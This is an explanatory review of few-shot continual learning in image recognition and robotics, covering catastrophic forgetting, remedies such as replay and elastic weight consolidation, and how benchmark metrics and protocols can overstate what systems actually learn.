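# Learning New Objects from a Few Examples Without Forgetting Old Ones: Few-Shot Continual Learning in Robotics and Driving

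## What it takes to add an object, and how success is scored

Few-shot continual learning means teaching a trained system new classes or tasks one after another, each from a handful of examples, without losing the earlier ones. The problem arises when a machine is deployed with a fixed list of things it can recognize or do and then encounters others. Image recognition researchers usually call it "few-shot class-incremental learning". Roboticists use the terms "continual" or "lifelong" learning, often for experiments with far more examples.

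Suppose the owner of a home robot holds up an unfamiliar mug, turns it around a few times, and wants the robot to fetch it and hang it on the rack from then on. Three parts of the robot's software are involved. A feature extractor, or backbone, turns each camera image into a long list of numbers. Two photographs of the same mug should produce similar lists, while a photograph of a bowl should produce a rather different one. A classifier or detector then uses the backbone's output. A classifier gives one label to the whole image, while a detector draws a box around each object and labels the box. The third part, the policy, turns images, and often an instruction, into movements of the arm and gripper. Some recent robots combine all three parts in one large pretrained network, a vision-language-action model (VLA), that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements.

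Adding the mug can mean changing any of these parts. If the backbone's numbers already separate this mug from the other crockery, the system may only need to average the numbers from the new photographs, store that average as a prototype (a point that stands for the class), and give each later image the label of the nearest prototype. If the mug has no handle and the gripper keeps dropping it, the policy has to change, because a new label won't help.

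Nearly every study uses the following terms. Base classes are the ones a system learned from plentiful data before deployment, and novel classes, like the mug, arrive later with few examples. A session is one step in the sequence, in which a new batch of classes or a new task arrives. A shot is one training example of a new class, such as a photograph for a classifier, a labeled box for a detector, or a recorded demonstration for a policy.

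### Why training on the mug alone fails

The obvious approach, training the existing network further on the mug pictures, causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of the ability to recognize earlier objects. A network's abilities are stored in its weights, millions of adjustable numbers, and many classes depend on the same weights. Training adjusts each weight to lower the error on the current examples. If those examples are all mugs, the error on bowls and spoons isn't counted, so nothing prevents training from changing the weights needed to recognize them. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to single digits and then to add two. After a single round of training on the second set, it no longer answered the first set properly.

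The effect is just as clear on current robots. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a physical robot arm five tasks in a row. The second was hanging a cup on a mug rack. After training on three more tasks without any old demonstrations mixed in, the policy scored 0 out of 100 on the cup task, while a policy trained only on that task scored 97.5. Each task had 500 demonstrations, so a lack of data did not cause the failure.

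Having only a few examples also makes overfitting more likely. Training minimizes the average error on the available examples, which serves as an estimate of the error on everything the system will meet later. The survey *Few-shot Class-incremental Learning for Classification and Object Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that this estimate is good with many examples and poor with few. For example, five photographs of a mug on the same oak table fit both the rule "squat blue cylinder" and the rule "anything on oak". A network that learns the second rule has overfitted, so it does perfectly on the five photographs but badly in the kitchen. The problem gets worse over a sequence of training sessions because each session starts from the network the previous one produced.

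These two difficulties call for opposite treatment. Holding a model's weights still helps it keep old abilities (stability) but makes it harder to acquire new ones (plasticity). In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) called the inability to learn a new task "intransigence", the opposite failure to forgetting. Evidence for this trade-off comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark of 130 robot manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations per task. The methods tested there prevented forgetting but generally learned new tasks less well than plain training on one task after another.

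The trade-off is probably not inevitable, though. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue that many settings of a large network's weights solve a given task equally well, so a setting that solves the new task is likely to lie close to the old solution. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret a strong trade-off as a sign that the network has run out of capacity or that the method uses that capacity badly.

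Retraining on all the old data plus the new examples of the mug prevents forgetting, because all the examples shape the weights jointly. But there are practical objections. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that storage grows with the number of tasks. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues add the computation required and the privacy risk of keeping old data, which for a home robot would include footage of people's homes. Zhu and colleagues call periodic retraining of a VLA on all accumulated data computationally prohibitive; their ten tasks alone came to 35 gigabytes. How serious these objections are depends on who is retraining. A company with a fleet of cars and its own data center can spread the cost over every vehicle. A robot that should learn the mug by this evening does not have that option, and neither does a robot maker that started from another firm's pretrained model and never had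 its training data.

### Four families of remedy

Replay mixes stored examples of earlier classes or tasks into the new training data, so the error on bowls and spoons counts again. The store can be much smaller than the original data, but training directly on a very small one overfits to the stored examples. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) therefore uses the store as a check. Before each update, its method (GEM) estimates whether the update would raise the error on any earlier task's stored examples, and if so substitutes the nearest update that would not. GEM still does better with a larger store. On a stream of 20 image tasks with 2,500 training images each, its final accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored images in total to 65.4% with 5,120. When privacy or storage limits prevent keeping real images, some methods train a generator to imitate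 them.

A different approach leaves the old data out and penalizes changes to the weights that the old task needs. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues. It minimizes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,old is its value after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is an estimate, computed from the old task's data, of how sharply the old error rises when that weight moves. Each weight is in effect on a spring, stiff where Fᵢ is large and slack where it is small.

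EWC works because it resists changes to some weights more than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier scramblings. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much more of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network retained the first task and also learned the second.

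Later work found weaknesses in EWC. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that it stores a separate set of importance values for every task and measures them where the gradients have nearly vanished, so the penalty can be too weak to have any effect. On 20 tasks of rotated digits, with 1,000 examples per task and a single pass through them, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured a final average accuracy of 55% for EWC and 86% for their own method. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested much larger networks on ten simulated tasks of moving groceries into a basket. EWC reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 70 to 61 percentage points for one robot policy and did not reduce it for the other. Replay reduced the loss to nearly zero for both policies.

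Distillation trains the updated network to reproduce the outputs of a frozen copy made before the session. The two networks have to be compared on some set of inputs, and a few pictures of a mug test very little of what the old network could do. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observe in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning from an Open-Set Perspective* that few-shot methods built on distillation store old examples, need a complicated update in each session, or cannot cope with only one example per class. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato add that if training holds the old outputs fixed, learning the new task cannot improve them.

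The remaining family of methods freezes the old parts and adds new ones. For recognition, this usually means a frozen backbone plus one new prototype per class; for a policy, it can mean a small extra module per task. The case for freezing is strong with few shots, because millions of weights don't have to be adjusted using only five images. Peng and colleagues report that methods that freeze the backbone normally beat methods that update it under the same setup. However, a system with frozen parts can still forget. The old prototypes stay where they were, but the mug's new prototype may lie so close to an older cup's that images of the cup now get the wrong label. Freezing also limits how well the system can describe new objects. *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that the last layer of a backbone trained on base classes had specialized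 in those classes. Using features from earlier layers improved accuracy on novel classes by up to 15%, but reduced it somewhat on the old ones.

### Scores from a table of sessions

To find out whether any of this works, testers measure every task met so far after each session. The results form a triangle. Here is an invented example with three tasks, scored from 0 to 100:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
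|---|---|---|---|
| After session 1 | 90 | | |
| After session 2 | 80 | 70 | |
| After session 3 | 60 | 65 | 75 |

The final average is the mean of the bottom row: (60 + 65 + 75) / 3 = 66.7. Image-recognition papers often report a different "average accuracy", the mean of the accuracies measured after each session on everything learned so far. If the tasks are equally large, those accuracies are 90, 75 and 66.7, which average 77.2. This is more than ten points higher than the final average because it includes the early sessions, when there were fewer objects to confuse.

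Backward transfer is the change in performance on earlier tasks after later ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute it by comparing the bottom row with the score each task had right after its own session, leaving out the last task because nothing came after it:

[(60 − 90) + (65 − 70)] / 2 = −17.5

Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean that later learning helped. Chaudhry and colleagues subtract a task's final score from the best score it ever had, rather than from its first. In the table above, this gives the same 17.5 points with the sign reversed, but the two measures can differ. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a task that scores 70, rises to 80 after the next session, and ends at 50, which is a loss of 20 points from its first score and 30 from its best.

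LIBERO's negative backward transfer (NBT) also reverses the sign, so higher is worse, and averages the loss over every later session rather than using only the last one. Task 1 lost 10 points after session 2 and 30 after session 3, an average of 20. Task 2 lost 5. The mean over the two tasks that have successors is 12.5. The same table therefore yields −17.5 or 12.5, depending on the paper's definition. Liu and colleagues' printed formula divides by the total number of tasks, although the last task has no successor and its term is undefined. Dividing by three here would give 8.3.

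Forward transfer is meant to measure how much earlier learning helps with a later task, but at least four different calculations share the name. They are easiest to compare on task 3, using a few more invented numbers. Just before session 3, the network scores 12 on task 3, while an untrained network scores 10. During training, the network's checkpoints average 55, and the best reaches 75. A separate network trained on task 3 alone reaches 70.

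- Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the score before any training on the task, minus the untrained network's score: +2. This is a head start with zero examples.
- Liu and colleagues average the success rate over checkpoints during training on the task: 55. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) spells out the bookkeeping: once the best checkpoint has appeared, its score stands in for all later ones, as if training had stopped there.
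- *LiMoDE* (2026), another robot-learning paper, uses the maximum success rate: 75.
- Zhu and colleagues subtract the score of the network trained on that task alone: 75 − 70 = +5.

The calculations that include a subtraction are the only ones that measure transfer in the ordinary sense. An average over checkpoints mostly reflects how fast the network learned, so an easy task will score well even without help from earlier tasks.

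LIBERO also reports an area under the success curve (AUC), which combines learning speed and retention by averaging a task's mean success rate during its own training with its success rates after each later session. If task 1 averaged 70 during its own training, then scored 80 and 60 after the two later sessions, its AUC would be (70 + 80 + 60) / 3 = 70.

Intransigence is the gap in score on the newest task between the continual learner and a reference network trained on the data of all tasks together. If the reference scores 85 on task 3 and the learner scores 75, intransigence is 10, and lower is better. The measure depends on a good reference, which joint training does not always produce. In the five-task robot experiment of Zhu and colleagues, the jointly trained policy averaged 82.6, while separate single-task policies averaged 86.9.

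Detectors need a different basic score because they can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. Average precision summarizes, for one class, the fraction of reported boxes that are correct as the detector reports more of them. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over classes, and Zhang and colleagues note that detection studies report it separately for base, new and all classes.

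A policy's basic score is usually its success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task. Zhu and colleagues instead gave credit for intermediate steps. A robot that grasped the cup and carried it to within 3 centimeters of the peg, but made no proper attempt to hang it, would get 50 out of 100 instead of the zero it would get under a success rate.

### Averages that look better than the system

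The common image benchmarks start with most of their classes already known, usually 60 of 100. A system that gets 80% on the 60 old classes and 20% on the 40 new ones has an overall accuracy of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56%. That looks respectable even though the system gets four out of five new objects wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of a system that, in the first session after base training, gets 100% on 60 old classes and 0% on 5 new ones, for an average of 92.3%.

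They propose reporting the harmonic mean of old and new accuracy as well:

2 × 80 × 20 / (80 + 20) = 32%

The harmonic mean falls to zero if either accuracy is zero, so it exposes a system that learned nothing new. It has become common; *Consistency-Driven Calibration and Matching for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), for instance, averages it over all sessions. But *Bias Mitigating Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) objects that high accuracy on base classes still raises the result. For example, a system with 40% accuracy on both old and new classes has a harmonic mean of 40%, and a system with 90% on the old and 26% on the new has about the same. The paper therefore reports the two accuracies separately, together with their ratio, which is 4 for accuracies of 80% and 20% and 1 when they are equal. This seems the best practice, and it requires only one extra column.

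Tang and colleagues offer a finer measure, generalized accuracy, which multiplies the weight of the base classes by a factor α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and at α = 0 it counts only the new classes. If the 40 new classes arrive in eight sessions of five, the system above scores 56% at α = 1 and 20% at α = 0, and the area under the curve of accuracy against α is about 43%.

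To show why the field needs something like this, Tang and colleagues construct a learner called "Lazy", which keeps 85% accuracy on the base classes and gets every new class wrong. On the 60-and-40 split it would end at 51% over all classes and average about 65% over the nine sessions, and they find that its ordinary average comes close to those of the leading methods. They also give it a "performance drop" of zero, which is correct if only the old classes are counted. The survey by Zhang and colleagues computes the drop from accuracy over all classes met so far, so the same learner falls 34 points, from 85% to 51%, even though it has forgotten nothing. Readers therefore need to check which classes a paper includes when it reports a performance drop.

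The Lazy learner is artificial, but in real experiments too, a network that learns less has less to forget. The 2026 study of pretrained robot policies trained one architecture in two ways, both with a stock of old examples for replay. Pretrained on images, text and robot data, it had a success rate of 86% and a forgetting score (NBT) of −0.03, where lower is better and 1 is total loss. Trained from scratch, it had a success rate of only 66% but a slightly better NBT of −0.04.

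The same paper describes the opposite unfairness, in which a policy that drops from 90% to 0% on a task adds 0.90 to its forgetting score, while one that drops from 40% to 0% adds only 0.40, though both now fail the task every time. Dividing each loss by the task's starting score makes both losses 1.0. In the three-task table, task 1's average loss of 20 points becomes 22% of its starting score, and task 2's loss of 5 points becomes 7%. The normalized score still measures only retention, so it means little without the success rate on new tasks.

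### Protocol choices that move a score

Two studies can use the same formula and still not be comparable because their test rules differ, most importantly in the number of shots. Image benchmarks mostly use five or ten per class. Peng and colleagues complain that few authors test with one, though a rare object often provides only one. Robot studies described as "continual" use very different amounts of data, with 50 demonstrations per task in LIBERO and 300 to 500 in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. A good retention score at 500 demonstrations is evidence about forgetting, but hardly evidence about whether a robot can learn a mug from five.

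The number of sessions matters because each one can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that detection studies more often add all the new classes at once than one after another, which is the easier test of memory. The order of tasks also matters. Liu and colleagues made robustness to task order one of their research questions because a robot in the real world often cannot choose what it meets first. The 2026 study of pretrained policies used the same order for every method, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how the results would change with another order.

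Methods also differ in how much old data the learner may keep. A method that stores 5,000 images is solving a different problem from one that stores none, and some papers describe the learner as having "no access" to old data even when it stores a few examples per class.

The number of training passes over the same examples is another hidden variable. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato increased it from one to five on their rotated digits, a plain network's final accuracy fell from 53% to 43%, and its backward transfer fell from −8 points to −40. Their own method, which has a memory, improved from 86% to 89%. A comparison at a single setting would have missed that extra passes hurt the plain network but slightly helped the one with a memory. This matters particularly in few-shot learning, where it is tempting to train on the same five photographs many times.

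Scores also depend on whether the tester reveals which task a test item belongs to. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a network that learns digits in pairs. If it is told that an image comes from the last pair, it only has to choose between 8 and 9; otherwise it must choose among all ten digits. When a session adds a single object, such as the mug, naming the session reveals the answer, so the test is meaningful only if the session is not named. Robot policies normally receive an instruction such as "hang the cup". Naming the task this way is legitimate, but it makes high scores easier to get than they are for a classifier that must pick out the mug from everything else.

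The score also depends on the backbone's earlier training data. Peng and colleagues warn that forgetting is a smaller problem from the start when the base and new classes are similar, as in a benchmark made up entirely of bird species. The overlap can be even greater with large pretrained policies. Zhu and colleagues point out that the standard robot benchmarks often appear in the pretraining data, so a high retention score may reflect old skills coming back rather than new ones surviving. Pretraining doesn't always help, either. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that basic supervised pretraining could hurt later learning, whereas the 2026 study, with far larger models and more varied data, found a clear benefit.

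Zhu and colleagues also found that some earlier studies had let information about future tasks leak into their tests. Robot policies rescale their movements to a standard range, and these studies had computed that range from the whole sequence of tasks, including the ones still to come, which a robot in service cannot do. In their own experiments, Zhu and colleagues fixed the range after the first task, which worked better than recomputing it for each new task.

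## The standard image test: five examples per class, session after session

Most of the published evidence on few-shot continual learning comes from one image-classification test. Tao, Hong and colleagues (2020) described it in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, using the example of a phone's photo album. The album sorts pictures into built-in categories, and the owner wants to add others but will label only a few pictures for each new category.

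After base training, each session adds new classes with five labeled photographs apiece, so a shot here is one photograph. Training in a session may use only that session's photographs. Afterwards the learner has to label test images from every class so far, and the tester does not reveal which session an image comes from. Tao and colleagues applied this procedure to three existing collections, and most later studies have kept their splits:

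| Collection | Content | Base classes | New classes | Later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | Everyday things and animals, 32 × 32 pixels | 60 | 40 | 8, with 5 classes each |
| miniImageNet | 100 classes from the large ImageNet collection, 84 × 84 pixels | 60 | 40 | 8, with 5 classes each |
| CUB200 | Bird species, 224 × 224 pixels | 100 | 100 | 10, with 10 classes each |

Only the later sessions are limited to five examples per class. In the base session, CIFAR100 and miniImageNet each have 500 training images per class, or 30,000 labeled images in total.

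Tao and colleagues' own method, TOPIC, trains the whole network in every session while keeping the layout of its feature space roughly fixed. It first builds a neural gas, a set of 400 reference points spread through the regions where base images fall, and stores one base image for each point. If later training moves that image's features, a penalty pulls them back. TOPIC then adds one point for each new class, and a second penalty pulls the new photographs toward their class's point and pushes neighboring points of other classes away.

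With ResNet18, a standard mid-sized image network, TOPIC's final accuracy was 29.4% over all 100 CIFAR100 classes, 24.4% on miniImageNet and 26.3% on CUB200. It beat the methods Tao and colleagues had adapted from ordinary continual learning. Plain further training had the lowest accuracy, with 17.2% on the bird images of CUB200. On miniImageNet, the network trained this way tended to label images from all 95 earlier classes as one of the five newest.

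But TOPIC's overall accuracy is lower than that of Tang and colleagues' "Lazy" learner, which never learns a new class. On CIFAR100 the network started at 64.1% on the base classes, so a lazy version of it would end at 0.6 × 64.1 = 38.5%, nine points above TOPIC. The same calculation gives 36.8% on miniImageNet and 34.3% on CUB200, both also above TOPIC.

TOPIC also did poorly in an independent test. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) ran it on 100 ImageNet classes and found that it performed well below the best alternatives. But this was ordinary continual learning, with plentiful images of the new classes, so the result is better evidence about forgetting than about learning from five images.

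### One stored average per class

The approach that became dominant keeps the backbone fixed after the base session and changes only the classifier. An early and influential example is *Few-Shot Incremental Learning with Continually Evolved Classifiers* (CEC, 2021). It represents each class by one vector, and a small attention network adjusts all the vectors whenever new ones are added, so that classes from different sessions stay distinguishable. Zhang and colleagues note that many later studies used CEC as their starting point. Its final accuracies were 49.1% on CIFAR100, 47.6% on miniImageNet and 52.3% on CUB200, according to the comparison in *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization* by Bao, Li and colleagues (2026). These are 20 to 26 points higher than the accuracies of TOPIC, which was published a year before CEC.

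The simplest version of the idea needs no attention network and no training in the later sessions. Write f(x) for the list of numbers that the frozen backbone produces from image x. The prototype of class c is the average over its K training images,

p_c = (1/K) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ)

and a new image gets the label of the nearest prototype:

label(x) = the class c for which ‖f(x) − p_c‖² is smallest

Some methods compare the angle between the two vectors instead of the distance. Either way, adding a class requires computing just one average and works even with a single photograph. Bao, Li and colleagues store each class average as 768 numbers and estimate that their memory grows by only about 3 megabytes for 1,000 classes.

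### Why few photographs put a new class at a disadvantage

The rule treats all prototypes alike, although an old one may average 500 images and a new one five. To see the effect in a simplified case, suppose the images of every class scatter around the class's true mean in the same way, with variance s² in each of d dimensions. Suppose also that the true means of an old class and a new class are a distance D apart, and that the old prototype is exact. The new prototype is an average of K images, so it misses its true mean by a random error with variance s²/K in each dimension.

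For a test image of the new class, the expected squared distances are:

- to the old prototype: D² + d·s²
- to the new prototype: d·s² + d·s²/K

The image gets the right label if the new prototype is nearer. The expected margin in its favor is the difference:

D² − d·s²/K

With d = 50, s² = 1 and D² = 60, the margin is 60 − 50 = 10 with one example and 60 − 10 = 50 with five. If the two classes were more alike, with D² = 40, the one-example margin would be −10, and an average image of the new class would lie closer to the wrong prototype.

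The same error helps the learner classify images of the old class. These images lie d·s² from their own prototype and D² + d·s² + d·s²/K from the new one, so their margin is D² + d·s²/K, which is 110 at one shot and 70 at five. A badly estimated prototype usually ends up far from all images, including the old ones, so the learner mistakes few old images for the new class. If the scatter is Gaussian, the one-shot learner in this example gets about two thirds of the new images and nearly all the old ones right, so testing only the old class would hide its errors on the new one.

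When two new classes are compared, the errors cancel and the expected margin is D², so this handicap applies only when a new class is compared with an old one. It is probably one reason why frozen systems are biased toward old labels.

Five shots are enough for more than 99% accuracy on both classes in this two-class example, but in the real test each image is compared with up to 99 wrong prototypes. Classes also differ in how widely their images scatter. Base training pulls the images of each base class together and pushes the base classes apart, but it does neither for classes it didn't include. In *Divide and Conquer*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted CIFAR100 features and saw that new classes lie closer to their neighbors than base classes do, which means a smaller D². The formula also assumes K independent photographs. Five frames from a robot's own video of one mug are nearly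 identical, so averaging them removes much less error than the formula predicts for K = 5.

### Making room in advance, or moving the prototype afterwards

Before any new class arrives, base training can widen the margin by spreading the classes out (a larger D²) or packing each one more tightly (a smaller s²). If s² fell from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the one-shot margin would rise from 10 to 35. Training with this aim is called forward-compatible. Bao, Zhang and colleagues describe several versions. FACT (2022) adds virtual prototypes during base training to keep regions of the feature space free for later classes. LIMIT rehearses on simulated few-shot sessions built from the base data. NC-FSCIL (2023) fixes the class positions in advance.

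FACT's results on the birds suggest that reserving room helps. FACT and CEC both started at about 75.9% on the base species, but FACT ended at 56.9% and CEC at 52.3%. But Bao, Zhang and colleagues point out that real new classes may not fall where the virtual ones were. NC-FSCIL has a more practical problem. Bao, Li and colleagues note that it needs the total number of classes beforehand, and the owner of a home robot could hardly supply that.

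Prototype calibration corrects the new class's average after it has been computed. *Breaking Forgetting* (Kang, Qian and Lu, 2025) describes two such methods that need no further training. TEEN adjusts prototypes with statistics from the base session, and BiMC also uses the match between images and text. The reasoning is that a few photographs give a noisy average, while similar base classes give a stable but slightly inaccurate estimate of where the new class should lie.

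In the two-class example, suppose the learner moves the new prototype halfway toward the old one. At one shot, this raises the new class's margin from 10 to 32.5 and lowers the old class's from 110 to 27.5, making the two far more even. At five shots, the same move lowers both margins, from 50 to 42.5 for the new class and from 70 to 17.5 for the old. The learner should therefore borrow less as photographs accumulate, because a setting tuned for one shot can do harm at five.

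Calibration also needs enough base classes to borrow from. TEEN ended at 52.6% accuracy on CIFAR100 in the usual test with 60 base classes. With only five base classes, it ended at 8.7% in *Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Yin, Na and colleagues, 2026).

### Generated photographs

If five photographs of a new class are too few, a system can also add generated ones. It can use generated pictures of old classes in place of stored ones too, which is called generative replay.

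Kang and colleagues do only the second. They train a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, on the base classes and then freeze it. For each new class, a language model writes a detailed description and the diffusion model generates matching images. CLIP, a frozen network trained on images paired with text, turns the generated images and the five real ones into features. The class prototype is a weighted average of the two sets of features.

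On miniImageNet the method ended at 60.1%, the same as Tri-WE, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The paper reports an average over sessions of 72.5%, but its nine session scores average 71.1%, so the lead over Tri-WE is about half a point instead of the reported 1.9. On the birds, Kang and colleagues do report base and new classes separately. In the last session their method beat CLOSER, a 2024 method, by 3.8 points on base classes and 3.7 on new ones.

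It is less clear that the generated pictures are the reason. In a test of the components on CUB200, adding the diffusion model alone lowered average accuracy from 77.9% to 75.8%, and adding the written descriptions alone lowered it by about as much. The paper calls both changes improvements, but accuracy rose only when they were combined, to 81.8%. The paper also argues that a system with no weight updates cannot forget, yet it reports that base accuracy declines over the sessions, though more slowly than CLOSER's. The decline happens because each session adds prototypes that old images can be wrongly matched to.

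Yin and colleagues use generated pictures for both purposes and select them more carefully. Their version of the test is also harder in one respect, because CIFAR100 starts with five base classes instead of 60. The other 95 arrive over 19 sessions, still with five photographs each. When a class first appears, the method searches for a short code that makes a pretrained diffusion model generate pictures of that class, and it needs only this code to produce more of them later.

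The method draws 200 candidate pictures per class and keeps 50. A small scoring network, trained once in the base session, rates each candidate on whether it matches the class name, resembles the class's real images, and differs from the other candidates. In a new class's prototype, the selected pictures get about 9% of the weight and the real photographs get 91%. Giving the selected pictures more weight reduced accuracy. If a picture of an old class scores nearly as high for a new class as for its own, training widens the gap between the two scores. It does the same if a real photograph of a new class scores nearly as high for an old class.

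Yin and colleagues' method reached a final accuracy of 79.0% on CIFAR100, compared with 62.4% for ASP, the method they built on. They also report the harmonic mean of old and new accuracy. Together, the two figures imply that their method got about 91% on the five base classes and 78% on the later 95, while ASP got about 89% and 61%. Nearly all the gain was therefore on the classes learned from five photographs each.

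Selecting the pictures matters a great deal. DDGR, an earlier generative replay method that uses a diffusion model, ended at 3.5% in the same test. The benefit varied across collections. On the birds, picture selection alone gave a harmonic mean of 81.8%. Adding boundary training lowered it to 79.9%, about the same as ASP's 79.8%, although average accuracy across sessions rose. Boundary training without the selected pictures in the base session reduced the harmonic mean to 9.2%.

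### Changing a small part of the network

The other recent line of work lets part of the network change, since its researchers consider a completely frozen one too rigid. Bao, Zhang and colleagues freeze the backbone but keep two copies of the small module that follows it. One copy stays as it was after the base session, and the other trains on each session's photographs together with one stored prototype per earlier class. The classifier uses the average of the two outputs.

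The combined network ended at 57.1% on CIFAR100, 58.8% on miniImageNet and 59.2% on CUB200. On CIFAR100, the frozen copy alone reached 51.0% and the trainable copy alone 54.2%, so combining them helped. The network began at 83.4% on the base classes, which make up 60% of the final test, so a learner that kept that accuracy and learned nothing new would score about 50.0%. The frozen copy scored only slightly higher, but the paper does not report old and new accuracy separately, so we can't tell whether it also failed to learn the new classes.

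*Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Khan, Al-Atrash and Ayub, 2026) applies the idea to the backbone itself. The method assigns 85% of the weights in each layer to the base session and a little under 2% to each later one, and it freezes each session's weights when that session ends. Weights reserved for later sessions get new random values at the start of every pass through the data, so that the current classes cannot come to depend on them. Without this step, final accuracy on CIFAR100 fell from 57.9% to 1.6%.

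The full method ended at 54.1% on miniImageNet and 62.5% on CUB200. Adding five classes took only about three seconds on one workstation graphics card. But one experiment suggests that changing the backbone after the base session adds little accuracy on CIFAR100. Final accuracy was 57.4% when the base session got 99% of the weights, leaving 1% for all eight later sessions together, and 57.8% when it got the usual 85%.

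Khan and colleagues also tried keeping all the old training images and mixing them with the new ones. This ended at 50.5% on CIFAR100, seven points below their method with no stored images, even though full access to old data is often treated as the upper limit on performance. Replaying everything keeps the model from forgetting the old classes, but the training set then has 500 images of each old class and only five of each new one.

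### How much of the score comes from the new classes

Neither of the last two papers separates old from new accuracy, but their scores do set a limit. If accuracy on the old classes did not rise after the base session, the old classes can have contributed at most 60% of the starting accuracy to the final figure on CIFAR100. The rest must have come from the 40 new classes. Dividing it by 0.4 gives the lowest new-class accuracy consistent with the published result:

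| CIFAR100, % | After base session | Lazy learner's final score | Actual final score | Lowest possible new-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 64.1 | 38.5 | 29.4 | 0 |
| *Few-Shot Incremental Learning with Continually Evolved Classifiers* | 73.1 | 43.8 | 49.1 | 13 |
| Bao, Zhang and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 18 |
| Khan and colleagues | 82.7 | 49.6 | 57.9 | 21 |

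The true figures are probably higher, because accuracy on old classes normally falls. If Khan and colleagues' network had dropped to 70% on the base classes, it would have had to get about 40% of the new images right. A product that recognizes 21% of new images is very different from one that recognizes 40%, but the headline number would be the same for both. Progress since 2021 also looks smaller when starting accuracy is considered. The final score rose by 8.8 points from CEC to selective backpropagation, but 5.8 of those points would have come from the better starting accuracy alone.

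Differences of a point or two between methods mean little. When Khan and colleagues reran earlier methods with a shared ResNet18 backbone, NC-FSCIL scored 49.4% on CIFAR100 instead of the published 56.1%, and 47.9% on miniImageNet instead of 58.3%. Part of the gap comes from the backbone, since NC-FSCIL's original one had more weights. They also report correcting errors in some methods' code, including the use of test images to choose settings, which inflates scores because the settings are then fitted to images that are supposed to be new.

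### Longer sequences and less familiar images

Eight sessions drawn from the same collection as the base classes are a fairly easy test. Khan and colleagues tried two harder ones. In the first, the network learned 60 miniImageNet classes and then 200 bird species, 20 per session, from five photographs of each species. Their method ended at 38.6% accuracy and the next best, WaRP, at 36.1%. FACT started with the highest accuracy, 79.2%, but ended at 22.6%, so the space it had reserved for new classes evidently did little to help it tell 200 bird species apart.

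This test is also much harder to do well on without learning the new classes, since they make up 200 of the 260. A version of Khan and colleagues' network that learned none of them would score about 18%, so the actual score of 38.6% implies at least 27% accuracy on the birds. That is still low for a system people hope to rely on, but the network did learn from five photographs per class, even though the birds were unlike its training data.

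The second test used 600 ImageNet classes as the base and added 400 more over 80 sessions. After 30 sessions, WaRP was slightly ahead of selective backpropagation, with 51.4% against 51.0%. After 80, WaRP had fallen to 12.9% and selective backpropagation to 39.1%. Khan and colleagues conclude that short sequences do not predict long ones, and the reversal supports them. But their own result is less impressive than the comparison makes it look. The network started at 72.5% on the 600 base classes, so if it had kept that accuracy and learned none of the new classes, it would have scored 43.5% on all 1,000. Selective backpropagation finished below that, although it was the best method of its type in the comparison.

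### Pretraining that already covered the "new" classes

The test assumes that the new classes are new to the network, but they may not be if a method starts from a large pretrained backbone. Khan and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because, they argued, one cannot separate what the system learned in the sessions from what it had already learned in pretraining.

All 100 miniImageNet classes come from ImageNet, the usual pretraining dataset, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many images of the 40 classes later introduced as novel. Papers that train from scratch on other datasets often still use a pretrained model for CUB200, a dataset of bird images. Khan and colleagues start from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 on CUB200, as do Bao, Zhang and colleagues, which may partly explain why scores on it hold up relatively well.

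It is hard to say how much this inflates the results because the evidence is mixed. Bao, Li and colleagues ran their method on a small network trained from scratch and on a much larger one pretrained on ImageNet. With the larger network, the final score rose from 58.5% to 59.9% on miniImageNet and from 56.2% to 58.8% on CIFAR100. The gain was smaller on miniImageNet even though all of its classes appear in ImageNet, which suggests that familiarity with the classes was not the main cause. But the pretraining used no class labels. The network learned only to fill in hidden parts of images, so it had seen the new classes without learning to tell them apart by name.

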